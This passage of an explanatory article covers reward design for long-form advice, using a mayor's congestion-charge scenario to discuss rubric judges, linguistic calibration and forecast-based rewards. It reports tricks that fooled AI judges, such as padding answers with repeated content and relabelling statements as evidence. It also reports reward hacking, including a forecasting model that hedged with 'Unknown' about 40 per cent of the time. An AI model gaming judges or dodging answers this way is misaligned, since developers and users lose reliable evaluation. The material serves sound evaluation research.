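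The test compares two reports on eight dimensions. Three of them assess whether the argument has enough relevant evidence, whether its warrants are explicit and its causes properly argued, and whether its conclusion has suitable limits and counterpoints. The others cover organisation, flow and consistency.

In one failure described in the paper, someone asks for advice on whether to resign from a job to take a funded doctorate at Princeton. The report lists the financial risks and career benefits, then favours going without saying when the benefits outweigh the risks. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a condition, such as having enough savings and tolerance for stress. The mayor's answer needs a condition too, for example that the charge should wait until the buses have room for 5,000 more people.

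Specific criteria made the judgements less subjective. Agreement among three trained annotators comparing reports was 0.37 without criteria, on the scale described earlier, and 0.71 with criteria written for each question. On warrants and causes alone, it was 0.73 with criteria. The team trained its own judge on verdicts that three larger models agreed on. This judge matched the annotators' preference in 73 to 75 per cent of comparisons, and the best alternatives came within two percentage points.

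The team then tried to fool the judges with 300 doctored reports. Repeating the same content in more words was the most consistently successful trick, and it worked to some extent even on the team's own judge. Relabelling existing statements as "evidence" also swayed some judges. Adding generic caveats did little, so an advisor would gain little by adding "this may vary" throughout its answer. When the doctoring removed a warrant, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often failed to penalise the gap. The team thinks such models supply the missing step themselves. A judge like that would read "traffic fell in Eastmere, so it will fall here" and assume that the two cities are similar.

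Of the four kinds, this check suits causal claims best. It can test a comparison when the comparison is used to justify a conclusion, and it can test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given. For a forecast, it can test only whether the stated limits are suitable. It doesn't test outside facts, so a well-constructed argument based on 6,000 bus places would score well even if that figure is wrong. The fact check therefore has to come first. This check also doesn't test where a judgement came from. The history report that Jing imagines borrows its causal judgement, but its citations are sound and its claims are properly supported.

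Zhao and colleagues built the test to evaluate reports and did not train a model on it. The tricks that worked on 300 reports would probably become more common if the test were used as a training reward.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

Linguistic calibration replaces the judge's opinion with a reader's forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts. The model may be unsure, as long as its answers give readers the right degree of uncertainty.

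The training has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question many times, and a larger model merges the answers into one paragraph. A claim that appears in nine of ten answers might be introduced with "I am 90 per cent sure that". The original model trains on these paragraphs and so learns to express doubt.

In the reinforcement stage, the model writes a paragraph on a topic without seeing the question that will follow. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer.

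Suppose the advisor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the morning buses have room for 6,000 people and a 40 per cent chance that they have room for 1,500. Suppose also that the reader believes what the advisor writes.

| What the answer says about the buses | Reward if 6,000 is right | Reward if 1,500 is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6,000", which leaves the reader 99 per cent sure | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |
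| "Probably 6,000, but there is a 40 per cent chance of only 1,500" | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| Nothing, so the reader spreads the probability over ten figures | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

The forecast reward is highest for an answer that gives the figure with honest uncertainty and lowest for one that leaves it out, whereas factual precision favoured leaving it out. The forecast reward could also discourage one-sided answers, because a reader who sees only the facts in favour of the charge will do badly on a question about spare bus places. This works only if the developer thinks to ask about the buses.

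Band and colleagues used trivia questions to train Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, for calibration, and compared it with a version rewarded for correct answers. Human readers got about 60 per cent of questions right with either model. The readers' calibration error, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy, was 0.404 with the correctness-trained model and 0.116 with the calibrated one. The first stage of the calibrated model's training alone had cut the error to 0.163.

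An error of 0.404 is what we would expect if readers were always certain and right 60 per cent of the time. The instructions told them to ignore what they already knew, so they had little reason to doubt a confident paragraph. A mayor who has met overconfident advisors would discount some of that confidence, so the benefit would be smaller. With simulated readers, the error also grew as questions became less like the training data, to 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones. Both were still far lower than the correctness-trained model's errors.

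This method suits forecasts best. For the claim that opposition will fade, a developer could collect cities that introduced a charge years ago, have the advisor write about each using documents from that time, and ask the reader what later polls showed. Those outcomes are already known, so training doesn't have to wait for results from the mayor's city. The method works for claims about cause or comparison only where the question has a settled answer, and it doesn't work for recommendations.

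Flattering the reader doesn't raise the reward, which depends on the outcome. But a simulated reader can misread vague phrases, and Band and colleagues note that many of their model's statements were plain percentages. Rewarding calibration can also teach a model to avoid answering. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model to forecast events from news. When the reward was the Brier score alone, which is based on the squared error of a probability, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. A reward that also gave credit for correct answers worked best.

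*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write each sentence together with a confidence score, so that the model can either lower its confidence or change what it says. The reward can penalise a confident error more than a hesitant one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compares a model's confidence with how often the model was right on a sample, then rewrites only the confidence wording to match that accuracy. Rewriting would suit a developer who can't retrain the model, but it can't teach the model to look up the passenger counts.

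### Choosing a score for each part

The choice depends on what would settle the claim.

| What settles it | How to score it | In the mayor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One document | Fact check, with a gate on the decisive facts | Claims 1 to 8, above all the bus places |
| An argument from several pieces of evidence | A rubric for the question, including whether the conclusion follows | The cause of Eastmere's drop, and whether Eastmere is a fair comparison |
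| A later event | A reader's forecasts on past cases | Whether opposition will fade |
| The client's priorities | Human experts, on a sample | Whether to act before the election |

The fact check should run first, so that an answer with a wrong decisive fact earns no reward for good reasoning. An answer stating that the passenger counts couldn't be found should pass the check, and its rubric score should reflect how much the missing counts matter. The reward for answers that pass is a weighted sum of the rubric score, the forecast score and the share of the remaining facts that are correct.

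Human experts are too expensive to score every answer. *ReportLogic*'s annotators earned about 28 dollars for each comparison. A run like Meta's produces 16,000 answers, so having one annotator read each answer once, in 8,000 pairs, would cost 224,000 dollars at that rate. Experts can instead write the reference answers and mark the decisive facts before training starts, then compare perhaps 200 pairs of recommendations at intervals during the run, at about 5,600 dollars a round. If the rubric judge's agreement with the experts falls from, say, 75 per cent of pairs to 60 per cent, the model has probably learned to write what the judge rewards rather than what experts prefer, and the developer should stop the run and change the rubric.
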